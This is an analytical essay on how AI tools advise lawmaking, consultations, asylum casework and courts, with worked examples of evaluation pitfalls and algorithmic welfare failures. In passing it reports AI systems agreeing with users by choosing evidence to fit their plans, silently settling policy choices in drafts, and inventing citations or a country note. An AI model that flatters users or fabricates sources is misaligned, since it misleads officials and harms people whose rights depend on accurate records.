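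AI advisers are also much easier to examine than human ones. An agency can keep every prompt and answer, but a minister can't keep a record of all her informal conversations. The agency can also use Conlon and Schwardmann's method of asking the same question twice, once as someone leaning towards a policy and once as someone leaning against it, and comparing the facts in the two answers. Volokh would test a program for prejudice in a similar way. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026), four commercial models divided a hypothetical social budget for Spain and Germany among twelve areas of spending. A finance ministry could run the same test with its own figures before relying on any model. Models can also check people. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) suggests using them to question officials' interpretations and expose possible bias.

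These advantages help only the agencies that use them. A log records what the AI wrote, so someone has to compare it with the source material to find what the AI left out. Comparing models won't reveal an error they all share. A rival aide who wants the minister's attention has a reason to point out what her colleague left out, but a second model can do so only if someone decides to consult it.

### What a limit on recommendations would stop

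An institution might let an AI system search, summarise and draft but forbid it to recommend a decision. This would remove a recommendation that a hurried official might anchor on, but the system's searches, summaries and drafts would keep most of their influence on the official's judgement.

| Effect | What the limit stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting facts | Very little | Summaries that determine what the decider reads |
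| Listing options | One option named as the best | The shortlist, unless the rule covers it too |
| Fluent wording | Arguments for the AI's own conclusion | Persuasive drafts and summaries |
| Agreeing with the user | Open approval of the user's plan | Evidence chosen to fit the plan |
| Shared errors | The same recommendation in every office | The same omission in every office |
| Loss of skill | Less practice at reaching conclusions | Less practice at finding and reading evidence |
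| Supplier influence | Direct influence on the choice | Influence on what people consider |

Officials can also easily bypass the limit by accident. An official who asks the system to draft reasons for refusing a claim has technically made the recommendation herself, and the system will give her a persuasive case for it.

An institution that bans only recommendations from an AI loses its easiest measure of the AI's influence, which is how often decision-makers override those recommendations. The AI can still influence decisions through summaries and option lists, which have no override rate and whose influence is harder to see.

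## AI advice in lawmaking

Parliaments mostly use AI to sort letters from the public, draft clauses, look for mistakes, summarise bills and write speeches, none of which a ban on AI recommendations would cover. An error in any of these tasks can end up in the law. The rules mostly set out who is responsible for the result rather than what AI may do.

### Sorting responses to a consultation

A bill often starts with a public consultation. Consult, the UK tool that sorted more than 50,000 responses about the water industry, first generates a list of themes from all the answers to a question. Officials edit and approve the list, and language models then assign one or more of the themes to each answer.

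The UK government says Consult was at least as accurate as people. The tool agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. But Consult could match either group, while each group could match only the other. If a third human group agreed with each of the first two 55% of the time, counting only identical sets of themes as agreement, it would match at least one of them at most about 78% of the time: one group in every case where the two differed (45%) and both groups in another 32.5%. Consult would still be ahead of that best case, but by about 5 percentage points rather than 28.

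The F1 score gives a fairer comparison. For a single response it is:

F1 = 2 × themes chosen by both / (themes chosen by the tool + themes chosen by the person)

If the tool picks two themes and a person picks the same two plus a third, the score is 0.8. On the water responses, Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, which scored 0.74 against each other.

These scores mean less when reviewers see the tool's themes first. In Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), the government team that built Consult tested it on a consultation about disability benefits. The 125 reviewers saw Consult's themes for each response and changed any they disagreed with. They left the themes unchanged for 73% of responses, whereas two reviewers working separately chose identical themes only 65% of the time. The team concluded the tool was at least as good as a human process.

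But both reviewers had started from Consult's themes. If each independently leaves the themes unchanged for 73% of responses, both will leave them unchanged for the same response only about 53% of the time, and they will match on the others only if they happen to make the same change. Reviewers would therefore tend to agree with the tool more than with each other even if the tool were mediocre.

The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports two tests of the department's tool for labelling consultation responses. The tool's F1 score was 0.75 when its labels were compared with those of people who hadn't seen its choices, and 0.93 on live consultations, where people corrected its choices. The two tests used different questions, which may explain part of the gap. Some of the rest is harmless, because a reviewer can reasonably accept a label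 she wouldn't have picked. But some of it is probably automation bias, and the scores can't show how much.

Quick review may be reasonable when responses are short. Reviewers of the benefits consultation took a median of 19 seconds per response, and those they handled in under five seconds averaged only 14 words. At 19 seconds each, however, the 22 hours of expert checks on the water consultation would cover only about 4,200 of the more than 50,000 responses. The UK government has announced that it will use Consult on major consultations without officials reading every response, although they will still review the themes and how the tool has sorted responses into them.

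### Common themes and rare objections

The tools may already be good enough to rank the most common themes. In the benefits test, reviewers' corrections moved the average theme by half a place, and only four of the 140 common themes moved more than two places.

However, an engineer who shows that a proposed rule can't work deserves more attention in a consultation than a thousand people who repeat a slogan. In the main phase of the benefits test, reviewers marked 4.5% of responses, or about 3,200, as making a substantive point that no theme covered. Unusual objections are especially likely to be among these. The transport ministry's tool, working without human help, missed about a quarter of the themes that people had found.

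People miss rare points too. The ministry's guidance recommends that analysts read 100 to 200 responses to draw up their themes, and an objection raised by one respondent in 1,000 has only an 18% chance of appearing in a random sample of 200. A tool that reads every response could do better, and the ministry's tool does search for rare themes. But an evaluation that treats the human list as correct gives the tool no credit for finding something people overlooked.

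Campaigns make counting themes riskier. The Independent Water Commission said that responses organised by the campaign groups 38 Degrees and Surfers Against Sewage greatly increased the numbers answering some of the water questions. It could note where this had happened because it knew which responses came from a campaign. AI can now write thousands of objections in different words, and Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School, told Stokel-Walker that a tool for objecting to UK planning applications already exists. He suggests allowing each citizen one contribution. That would limit mass-produced responses, but departments would have to check people's identities, which might put off some who have good reason to stay anonymous.

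### One wrong word in a tax bill

In August 2026 Politico reported that congressional staff and outside groups were using Claude and ChatGPT to draft bills. The drafts go to the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into legal text. Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, warned that AI will miss the differences between a credit, a deduction, an exclusion and a grant, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*.

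These terms have very different effects. A deduction reduces taxable income, and a credit reduces the tax itself. An exclusion leaves some of the money a person receives out of taxable income from the start, while a grant is a payment. Suppose a member wants to give households $1,000 of help with insulation. The table shows what each household would gain, assuming an ordinary credit that can't exceed the tax owed and a tax-free grant.

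| Term in the bill | Owes no income tax | Pays 12% on its last dollar of income | Pays 37% on its last dollar of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 deduction | $0 | $120 | $370 |
| $1,000 exclusion | $0 | $120 | $370 |
| $1,000 credit | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $1,000 grant | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If the member wanted to help poor households but the draft says "deduction", the law will give the poorest nothing and the richest the most, even though the clause reads well. Similarly, a bill that defines "state" as only the 50 states may exclude Washington DC and tribal nations from a federal programme.

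The evidence that AI drafts are overwhelming the office is weaker. An anonymous adviser told Politico that the office's lawyers take longer to fix them than to start from scratch. Warren Burke, who now leads the office, has told Congress that outside text, whether written by a person or a computer, often takes significantly longer to review. But the 72% rise in requests that Politico reported covers only the first 60 days of the current Congress. Over the first 13 months, requests rose by 5.7%, from 21,979 to 23,239. The lawyers' average experience has also fallen by 22% since the 116th Congress, which could make any difficult draft slower to fix.

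Politico found no entirely AI-written bill that was put to a vote in either chamber. This is not reassuring about the office's checks, because staff do not reliably admit using AI. One staffer told Politico that using it still feels taboo.

### Drafting before deciding

Even a correct first draft can cause a problem if it arrives too early. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes the method of Ward Hussey, the main drafter of US tax law for much of the postwar period. Members of Congress first discussed a proposal as a set of ideas. Hussey then questioned their staff about the choices it involved, their consequences and the alternatives before writing the text. He would presumably have asked the member with the insulation plan whether people who owe no tax should benefit.

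A chatbot asked for a bill usually writes one and picks an answer to that question without mentioning that there was a choice, so the member may never find out. TaxProf Blog does not blame AI for the whole decline, since the main tax committee in the House had already begun in the mid-1990s to require full legislative text before its discussions. It also suggests that staff could recover some of Hussey's questioning through conversation with AI. That seems plausible, because a model can easily list the choices a draft leaves open, but somebody has to ask for the list before asking for the bill.

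Some drafting tools are designed around a legal constraint. In January 2026 the Republican Study Committee, a conservative group in the House, published a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts, prepared with help from its "Byrd Bot". The tool searches documents and generates text meant to satisfy the Senate's Byrd Rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026). The rule requires provisions in certain bills that can pass with a simple majority to affect the budget. Drafting text to meet the rule is legitimate work for a lawyer, but a tool that keeps rewording a policy until it qualifies may also change what the policy does.

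In the UK, specialist lawyers in the government's Office of Parliamentary Counsel draft government bills, while a separate House of Commons office helps individual members with bills and amendments. In *Legislative Drafting*, a parliamentary answer, Smith (2026) says staff in the Commons office can use Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. The member takes responsibility for the text by presenting it, but the Commons keeps no record of whether or when anyone used Copilot. If an AI-drafted clause later caused problems, the public could hold the member responsible without knowing how the mistake came about.

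### Gemini and the reasons for transport rules

Ministries, rather than parliaments, write much of the law that people live under. The US Department of Transportation plans to use Google's Gemini to draft supporting text for new regulations, as ProPublica first reported. The plan is part of a wider federal effort to speed up deregulation. This text matters because US agencies have to justify their rules, and courts read the justification when someone challenges a rule.

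Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Stokel-Walker that he was shocked by how casually officials admitted using AI. If they skip required procedures, he said, a judge can strike a rule down as "arbitrary and capricious". Statutes mostly lack this protection, because courts can review whether an agency really considered the evidence but usually can't do the same for Congress. The protection works only if someone sues, and fluent reasons written after officials have made up their minds may be hard to distinguish from the real ones. An agency could guard against this by writing down its main reasons before it asks Gemini to expand them.

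### A missing phrase in Estonia

Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, voted in December 2025 to lower the tax on remote gambling in stages. The final text mentioned only games of skill, so online casinos, which offer games of chance, owed no tax from January 2026. The estimated loss was about €2 million a month.

People found the problem before AI did, although Stokel-Walker's article credits an AI tool built by a member of the public with flagging it. SBC News' *Estonia inadvertently abolishes online casino tax* (2026) reports that Aivar Kokk, a member of the parliament's finance committee, told journalists about it. After seeing the news, Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, gave Claude and Gemini the existing law and the amendment and asked whether there were any inconsistencies. Both models found the error immediately, according to *From Slip-Up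 to Solution*.

The mistake also shows how easily an error survives human checks. Tanel Tein, the member who led work on the amendment, said the words "skill games" were added through a comment from the finance ministry in September, removed in a November correction, and put back in the version for the second reading. The finance minister, Jürgen Ligi, replied that the bill had come from parliament and had skipped the usual approval rounds, as ERR News' *Finance minister, Eesti 200 MP blame officials for online casino tax mixup* reports. Parliament corrected the text in February. The ministry estimated that the state had lost around €4 million by then, although casinos gave back €500,000 in donations, according to ERR News' *Casinos voluntarily pay €500,000 in donations after tax error*. The parliament's administration dismissed an official over the affair, though its director told ERR that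 the error was not the only reason, as SBC News (2026) reports.

Ilves then spent three or four hours building a tool that checks every draft bill in the Riigikogu. Officials told him they had used it to find and correct other slips. He admitted that some of its "high risk" warnings were very pedantic. The tool reads only the draft bills, not the laws they would amend.

His first test shows that the models could have caught this error, but he already knew it was there. The tool's usefulness in daily work would depend on how often it raises false alarms. Suppose a parliament considers 200 bills a year and four contain a serious drafting error. A tool that finds all four, but also raises a serious warning about 20% of the other 196, would flag about 43 bills, and only about one warning in eleven would be right. The tool may still be worth using. Preventing the Estonian error would have saved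 €4 million, which pays for a lot of lawyers' time, and a lawyer can check a warning by reading the clause. Of all the uses of AI in lawmaking, this is the easiest for people in all three positions to accept, as long as staff keep proofreading the bills it doesn't flag.

### Summaries and amendments for busy members

Members of Congress rely on summaries because they can't read every bill. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which provides Congress with nonpartisan analysis, spent two years testing how well six AI models summarized about 1,000 bills. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee in June 2026 that fewer than 3% of the summaries met CRS standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) notes that she was also asking for $1.6 million a year for better models and specialist staff.

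This result is not directly comparable with the scores above 0.8 for sorting consultation responses. An F1 score gives partial credit for each response, whereas a bill summary with one wrong sentence presumably failed. The early tests also used now-outdated models. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat bill summaries as ancillary work that needs little oversight. Donfried's staff have since divided the job into smaller steps, and she told the Committee on House Administration that AI could help with one of the first steps, identifying which bills are about to reach the House floor.

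The day before that hearing, Representative Anna Paulina Luna had to explain why a summary of one of her amendments contained the words "Claude responded". She said that most staff use AI and that she had not used it to write the amendment. This may well be true, but the summary matters too, because colleagues with little time may read only that.

Officials at the European Parliament have reported a surge in AI-written amendments, some of which cite laws that do not exist. In November 2026, the parliament's secretary-general, Alessandro Chiocchetti, said its lawyers had taken two days to disprove incorrect legal advice from ChatGPT that one member had relied on (quoted by the Italian news agency AGI in *Metsola mette in guardia gli eurodeputati*, 2026). AI makes legal claims easy to produce but does little to make them easier to refute. Chiocchetti would still like AI to help his staff manage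 the thousands of amendments they receive. The Italian Chamber of Deputies backs a project that summarises committee amendments and checks bills against drafting standards, and Brazil's lower house is expanding a system that classifies legislative material.

### AI-written speeches and how to detect them

The Economist estimated in September 2026 that AI had drafted one in ten of the words spoken in British parliamentary debates, up from almost none in 2024. More than half of MPs barely used AI for speeches, but those who used it tended to use it a lot. Australian and Canadian members' speeches were flagged for AI use at three times the British rate. Researchers at Edinburgh Napier University and Chalmers University of Technology found AI-assisted content in 243 of 4,200 Westminster speeches (5.8%) and in nearly 10% of motions in the Swedish parliament's 2025–2026 session, according to LBC's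 *Concern for accuracy*.

The two British figures are compatible because one is a share of words, the other is a share of speeches, and they come from different methods. The university researchers searched for phrases and word combinations that language models tend to use. The Economist used Pangram, a detector trained on large collections of text to learn which patterns distinguish AI text from human writing. It estimates which of the two a new passage resembles more.

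False alarms matter a lot when the true share is low. If a method wrongly flagged 2% of human speeches, it would produce about 84 false alarms in 4,200, a third of the number the researchers found. Pangram claims a rate of only one in 24,000, which would mean less than one false alarm in 4,200 speeches. The Economist also ran it on speeches from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and it flagged hardly any, which is good evidence that it doesn't mistake ordinary parliamentary language for AI text. The test can't rule out that some people have since begun to write like chatbots, which is more or less how one MP explained his assistant's style.

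The overall trend is therefore more reliable than an accusation against any one member. Even a correct result doesn't show whether the MP or the AI worked out the argument, which is the most important question. An MP who had AI polish the wording of her own argument could get the same result as one who asked for a speech and read out whatever came back. A member who got her whole position from a chatbot and then wrote the speech herself would go undetected. Steve Yemm, a Labour MP who openly credits AI, says his office uses it within parliamentary guidelines for many tasks, including preparing speeches.

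British voters dislike AI in speeches more than in any other kind of political writing, according to polling for The Economist. They may not know how many speeches human assistants write. But an assistant works for the member and can be asked what she meant, and there is little debate when two members both read out the same model's arguments.

### Who has to disclose, and who has to check

Roberta Metsola, the European Parliament's president, warned members in November 2026 against relying too much on AI. She said they may use it to help draft amendments, but it can't replace discussion with colleagues or the critical thinking that hard decisions need, and people should know where members have used it. Chiocchetti's planned guidelines would have users disclose AI use, keep sensitive material out of public tools and check everything before sharing it.

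European Parliament staff have had to disclose AI use since 2024, but members don't yet have to disclose it in speeches or amendments. Extending this obligation to members may require a change to the parliament's Rules of Procedure, according to Kitson (2026) in *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*.

The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that the parliament has also passed a resolution, by 405 votes to 133 with 60 abstentions, that accepts AI as a support for lawmaking but opposes "purely automated political decisions". This position is easy to agree to because nobody is proposing to let software vote. The resolution does little to settle what should happen when a member votes for an amendment she can't explain.

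Congress got its first AI guidance after about 150 chiefs of staff attended a private meeting in 2024. An aide who uses Claude for much of his work told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that staff may not enter constituents' data, but he doesn't know all the rules. Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* finds no regulation that limits the use of AI in writing laws or requires a person to draft them.

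| Where | What the rule or practice requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| UK consultations | Officials review Consult's themes and how it has sorted responses | Whether anyone reads a particular response |
| House of Commons | The member answers for the text she presents | Whether AI wrote it |
| US Congress | Guidance for staff, with limits on entering data | Who drafts, and whether they disclose AI use |
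| US regulations | Agencies must follow set procedures and courts can review them | Rules that nobody challenges |
| European Parliament | Staff disclose AI use | Disclosure by members |

Disclosure is easy, but on its own it is a weak safeguard. If a third of bills carry the same notice, members will ignore it. The Economist cites an analysis that found AI text in one-third of the laws proposed in Norway's parliament, so this could happen soon. A more useful notice would specify what AI did and who checked it, for example that AI wrote the first draft of clause 4 and a named lawyer checked every reference.

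### Where the three positions part

Supporters of all three positions could accept Consult for counting how many people raised a common theme. They disagree about whether the count can replace reading. Someone who thinks representatives owe citizens a hearing will want a person to read at least the responses that fit no theme. Someone who only wants an official to be responsible could accept a person reading a good sample. A supporter of wide use would point out that people using the human method may read just 200 responses before fixing the themes, and would question whether that is any more respectful.

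A department could settle much of this with consultations it has already finished. Specialists who haven't seen the AI's themes would read all the responses and list the points that ought to have changed the proposal. The department would then count how many of those points reached ministers through the tool and how many through ordinary analysis. If the tool passed on more of them, the old method would be hard to defend on democratic grounds. But a good average score would not make up for losing objections from a small group that the policy affected badly.

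On drafting, the first two positions are closer to each other than to the third. Both require the member to understand what she is proposing, because she will have to defend it in debate. Under the third, the standard is the quality of the text. Burke's office could compare drafting with and without AI by giving its lawyers the same instructions from members and giving a randomly chosen half of the lawyers an AI first draft. Experts who didn't know which bills had begun with AI would count the errors, and the office would record the hours spent. The experts should also count the policy choices in each draft that nobody had raised with the member. This count matters most, because a draft with perfect references may still contain such a choice, such as which households get help with their insulation.

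Experiments cannot settle who should choose a policy. An AI model can calculate what each household would gain from a tax deduction or credit, probably faster and more accurately than a legislator's staff. But voters elect legislators to decide which households should gain, and a legislator who let AI decide would be giving away that part of the job. This is a good reason not to ask an AI adviser which option to support, even where it is sensible to ask about the consequences of each.

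A study could test whether members are unintentionally letting AI models set their priorities. It would check whether members who use a particular model drift towards its priorities while similar colleagues who don't use it keep their own. This would require records of who used which tool and when, which the Commons does not keep.

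## AI advice in decisions about people's rights

If AI advice is wrong about one person's asylum claim, criminal sentence or benefits, that person may be the only one who could recognise the mistake, but often never sees the advice. Mistakes in a bill are more exposed, because lawyers, lobbyists and journalists may all read it and any of them might notice.

### What the asylum trials measured

The Home Office tested its interview summary tool in two eight-week phases in 2024. Caseworkers who had the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies that a review normally takes about 72 minutes. The policy search tool saved 37 minutes per case, 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. Caseworkers logged these times themselves.

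The Home Office also reported that the summaries made decisions neither better nor worse. This finding is limited because specialists read every summary before any caseworker did, and withdrew the 9% that were inaccurate or had missing information. The trial therefore could not show how faulty summaries affect caseworkers' decisions.

It was also small. Caseworkers logged 334 cases with the summary tool and 95 without it, and quality reviewers checked only a sample of the decisions. The UK's chief inspector of borders and immigration reports in *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) that Home Office reviewers rated about 6% of sampled decisions as unsatisfactory and wrong in the year to October 2025. At that rate, 95 cases would contain about six wrong decisions, so the tool could have doubled the error rate without anyone noticing. The Home Office called for a full evaluation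 after the launch.

Since the launch in April 2026, the Home Office has not checked every AI summary of an asylum interview before use. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that specialists had checked 203 summaries by the time the department answered a freedom of information request. Of these, 45 (22%) failed and 139 passed, and the results for the other 19 are unexplained. A second review covered 56 doubtful summaries, and 30 failed again. Those 30 alone are about 15% of the sample, well above the pilot's 9% failure rate, but the two rates are not strictly comparable because the markers used different criteria and may not have picked the 203 at random.

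Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation that wants the tools suspended, reports in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that 0.3% of summaries were checked between April and July. This figure is probably an estimate, since according to Illingworth the Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool produced.

The marking form is more worrying than the failure rate, because a summary can pass without the fact on which the claim depends. A summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or if it scores badly for factual consistency. Specialists also score its relevance, which includes whether it left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score cannot make it fail.

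### How an omission can undo a credible account

An asylum applicant has to show a well-founded fear of persecution. Few people who flee bring proof, so a claim often depends on whether the caseworker believes the applicant. An AI summary of a claim could leave out that police detained the applicant for a month after a protest.

1. He describes the detention halfway through a long interview. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion that the group commissioned from barristers, cites research suggesting that language models handle the middle of a long text less well than its beginning and end.
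2. He later sends a doctor's letter linking scars on his wrists to his time in custody. The caseworker looks at the summary and finds no mention of custody.
3. She concludes that he added the detention afterwards to strengthen his claim.
4. Because she now doubts his honesty, she also gives less weight to his account of the protest, for which his word is the only evidence.
5. The government's note on his country says that police rarely pursue ordinary protesters but often rearrest people they have held before. Without the detention, he appears safe to return.

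Each step is reasonable given the one before it, and the refusal letter may read well. The same mechanism can favour an applicant, for instance if a summary obscures a conflict between two dates that a careful reader would have asked about.

The rule that caseworkers read all the evidence should prevent this, but it may not be enough. Alsherif and Deen (2026) say in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that caseworkers do not have to verify the AI's output against the original. A caseworker could read the transcript on Monday, as the rule requires, and write the decision from the summary on Thursday. Pilot users said that the summary worked as a refresher. Using it this way is a sensible way to save 23 minutes, but it means that she relies on the summary most when her memory of the transcript has faded.

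The barristers doubt that the summaries save any time if caseworkers must consider the whole transcript to confirm each one. A refresher could still save some time, but only if caseworkers don't reread the passages it covers.

The applicant would be the best person to check the summary. He can correct the interview record, but officials don't tell him that AI has summarised it or show him the summary. The barristers suggest showing it to him or his adviser before the decision. This would require translation and take some extra days, but that seems a small burden compared with the £4,000 cost of an asylum appeal, a figure the opinion cites from The Times.

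They are also unconvinced by the policy search tool. The Home Office writes the country notes that the tool searches, so it could rewrite them if caseworkers find them dense. The pilot measured the tool's accuracy mainly by asking caseworkers whether they were confident in it (5% were not), which is weak evidence that its answers were right.

### The legal challenge and the human baseline

The barristers conclude that the Home Office's use of both tools is likely to be unlawful. They argue that the department has not followed the government's own AI Playbook, and point to possible breaches of data protection law, the duty to consider equality, and the ban on returning people to torture or inhuman treatment. EIN, an immigration law information service, reports that the barristers think applicants could use these findings to challenge decisions. The opinion is one side's argument, not a ruling.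 The Home Office would presumably answer that trained caseworkers make every decision and that the tools cannot be used alone.

The borders inspectorate may look into the Home Office's AI asylum tools next year. It has asked Open Rights Group for more information but won't confirm its topics in advance, according to WIRED reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office says it will publish updated evaluations.

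Asylum decisions were often poor without the summary tool. Tuckett's inspectors calculated that 54% of sampled decisions were satisfactory, although the Home Office's figure was 62%. Another 40% contained serious errors but probably reached the right result. Caseworkers generally had two hours for an interview, which many found too short, and some asked applicants to limit their answers. Staff turnover was 42% a year.

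The time that AI summaries save will probably go into more cases unless the Home Office promises it to interviews. The department raised its productivity targets in July 2025, and 84% of caseworkers who answered the inspectors' survey thought senior managers prioritised quantity over quality. If the time did go to interviews, each could be 23 minutes longer. A supporter of wide use could reasonably say that these officials need help, and that longer interviews might improve decisions more than the summaries could harm them.

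Banning AI would not necessarily remove it either. Inspectors found that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in decision letters and interviews. In July 2026 The Guardian reported the case of a Moroccan woman who had fled with her child from an abusive forced marriage. The Home Office refused her asylum, citing a country note that nobody could find. The judge who heard her appeal said that the department's country information team could not confirm the note existed, and that the earlier decision showed signs of AI use. *СМИ* (2026), an account of the case by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, states that AI invented the note. The judge's quoted remarks are more cautious and don't establish which tool anyone used.

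### What courts allow and forbid

AI may also be used when an applicant appeals. UK immigration judges can use a restricted version of Copilot to outline cases, summarise bundles of evidence, build timelines and list the disputed issues, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. They must not use it for analysis, but they may ask it to compare a draft decision with summaries of the evidence and point out omissions.

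Using AI to look for omissions is a good idea if it compares the summary with the evidence itself. If it compares the summary with another AI summary, the month in detention may be missing from both. A tribunal is supposed to catch the Home Office's mistakes, so it should be especially careful about relying on a tool similar to the Home Office's.

The best-known ruling on risk scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges after a drive-by shooting. A commercial scoring tool called COMPAS rated him high risk, and the trial judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy because the company kept its method secret.

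The court ruled against him. The trial judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the court accepted that other factors supported it. But the ruling bars later judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score can be one factor in deciding whether an offender can safely stay in the community, but it can't be the deciding one. Judges must give independent reasons for the sentence, and reports containing a score must include a warning about its limits, including concerns that it may rate minority offenders as higher risk too often.

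These limits depend heavily on a judge's ability to separate the score from everything else she knows. Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify them in a separate opinion, writing that courts may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Neither the judge nor anyone else can be sure whether she considered the score or relied on it unless she recorded a view before seeing it.

In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court considered a judge's use of ChatGPT. The judge, in Cartagena, had asked it whether an autistic child was exempt from therapy fees and quoted its answer in his judgment. The court found no breach of due process, because the judge had made the decision himself, on legal grounds. Under the ruling, AI may not replace a judge in interpreting facts, weighing evidence, giving reasons or deciding a case. It may help with administration and with correcting or condensing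 text, but judges must disclose its use and verify the output. The court also ordered the judiciary's governing council to produce guidance.

The Kerala High Court in India issued a stricter policy in July 2025 for the district courts it supervises. Judges and staff may not use AI to reach any finding, relief, order or judgment. They may use only approved tools, which excludes most public chatbots. They must also verify the results and record each use.

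| Ruling or policy | Forbidden | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* | Using a risk score to decide on prison or its length, or letting it settle whether someone can stay in the community | Considering the score for alternatives to prison and conditions of supervision |
| Colombia, T-323 | Replacing the judge in interpreting facts, weighing evidence, reasoning or deciding | Administration and help with text, with disclosure and checks |
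| Kerala | Reaching findings, reliefs, orders or judgments with AI, and using unapproved tools | Approved tools for permitted tasks, with checks and records |
| UK immigration tribunals | Analysing the case | Outlines, summaries, timelines and checks of drafts |

All four leave the judgement to a person, as someone who values role-reversible judgement would want. None bans AI summaries of evidence outright, although the Colombian rule could exclude a summary that also interprets the evidence.

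### Errors that judges signed

Recent mistakes mostly came from using AI for research and drafting. In July 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew a ruling after lawyers pointed out invented quotations and misreported case outcomes. The same month Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, replaced an order that named parties who weren't in the lawsuit. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published in October, Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

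In 2025, a junior civil judge in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh cited four non-existent judgments in a property dispute. The state's High Court accepted that she had acted in good faith and upheld her order because the legal reasoning was sound without them. But in February 2026 the Supreme Court said that a decision based on fake judgments would be misconduct, not merely an error.

The American mistakes slightly weaken the comparison with human aides. Judges have long signed text that clerks drafted, but a clerk who summarises a case she has read rarely invents quotations from it. A judge who checks a draft only for the errors clerks usually make may miss the ones AI makes.

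Requiring someone to open every cited case might have prevented these errors. A rule against letting AI decide would not have, since the judges could all say they had made the decisions themselves. In the two American cases, lawyers found the mistakes because they knew the law and had a reason to read closely. An asylum applicant without a lawyer is much less likely to notice that a country note doesn't exist.

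### How a flag became a debt in the Netherlands

The two best-known failures in welfare involved older technology rather than language models, but they still show how officials can turn a weak signal into a serious penalty.

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to score the risk that an application for childcare benefit was wrong. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model worked and how a parent could end up in debt.

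1. The model gave her application a score. Whether she had Dutch nationality was one of the factors.
2. A high score sent the application to an official, who wasn't told why it was high.
3. The official asked for documents and could stop the payments in the meantime.
4. If a document was missing, or she couldn't prove she had paid her full share of the childcare costs, the authority could treat her as having no right to any benefit.
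5. It then reclaimed the whole year's money. If it also classed the mistake as deliberate or grossly negligent, it refused her an affordable payment plan.

Suppose she had received €12,000 and couldn't prove she had paid €400 of her own contribution. Under this all-or-nothing reading of the law, she would have owed the full €12,000.

A person reviewed the high-scoring applications, but having a "human in the loop" did not prevent the harm. Officials applied the law in a way that left little room for mercy, and the country's highest administrative court accepted that interpretation until October 2019. The model was also only one of the ways parents were drawn into the scandal. Fraud investigators stopped benefits for many parents simply because they used a childcare agency under suspicion. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

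### How an average became a debt in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple arithmetic. People on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office had annual earnings totals from their employers.

1. A computer compared the two records and flagged any mismatch.
2. The welfare agency asked the person to explain it, sometimes years later, when old payslips were hard to find.
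3. If they didn't answer or couldn't prove their earnings, the computer spread their income evenly over the fortnights in the period.
4. It recalculated their benefits as if they had earned that average every fortnight, and counted the difference as a debt.
5. The agency demanded the money, in some cases through debt collectors or by taking tax refunds.

Someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose her job and correctly claim benefits for 13 fortnights. Her income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. If the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200, the computer would calculate that she should have received only A$200 a fortnight, because A$600 − 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$200) = A$200. Her debt would be 13 × A$400, or A$5,200, although she owed nothing.

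Averaging could be a reasonable way to choose which records to investigate. Before Robodebt, officials would often ask an employer for the actual figures. The scheme skipped that step and made the person disprove the estimate. In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaging alone was not enough to establish a debt. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people.

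A more accurate flag would have helped some people in both countries, but it would not have made the penalties fair. An agency has to examine what happens after the advice as carefully as the advice itself, and it should never treat someone's failure to reply as proof that the flag was correct.

### How much depends on which person decides

Decisions people make without AI can also be arbitrary. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) examined hundreds of thousands of US asylum decisions, including about 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. In the Miami court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Nationwide, female judges granted 54% of claims and male judges 37%. Applicants mostly can't choose their judge, so differences this large are hard to explain by the merits of their claims.

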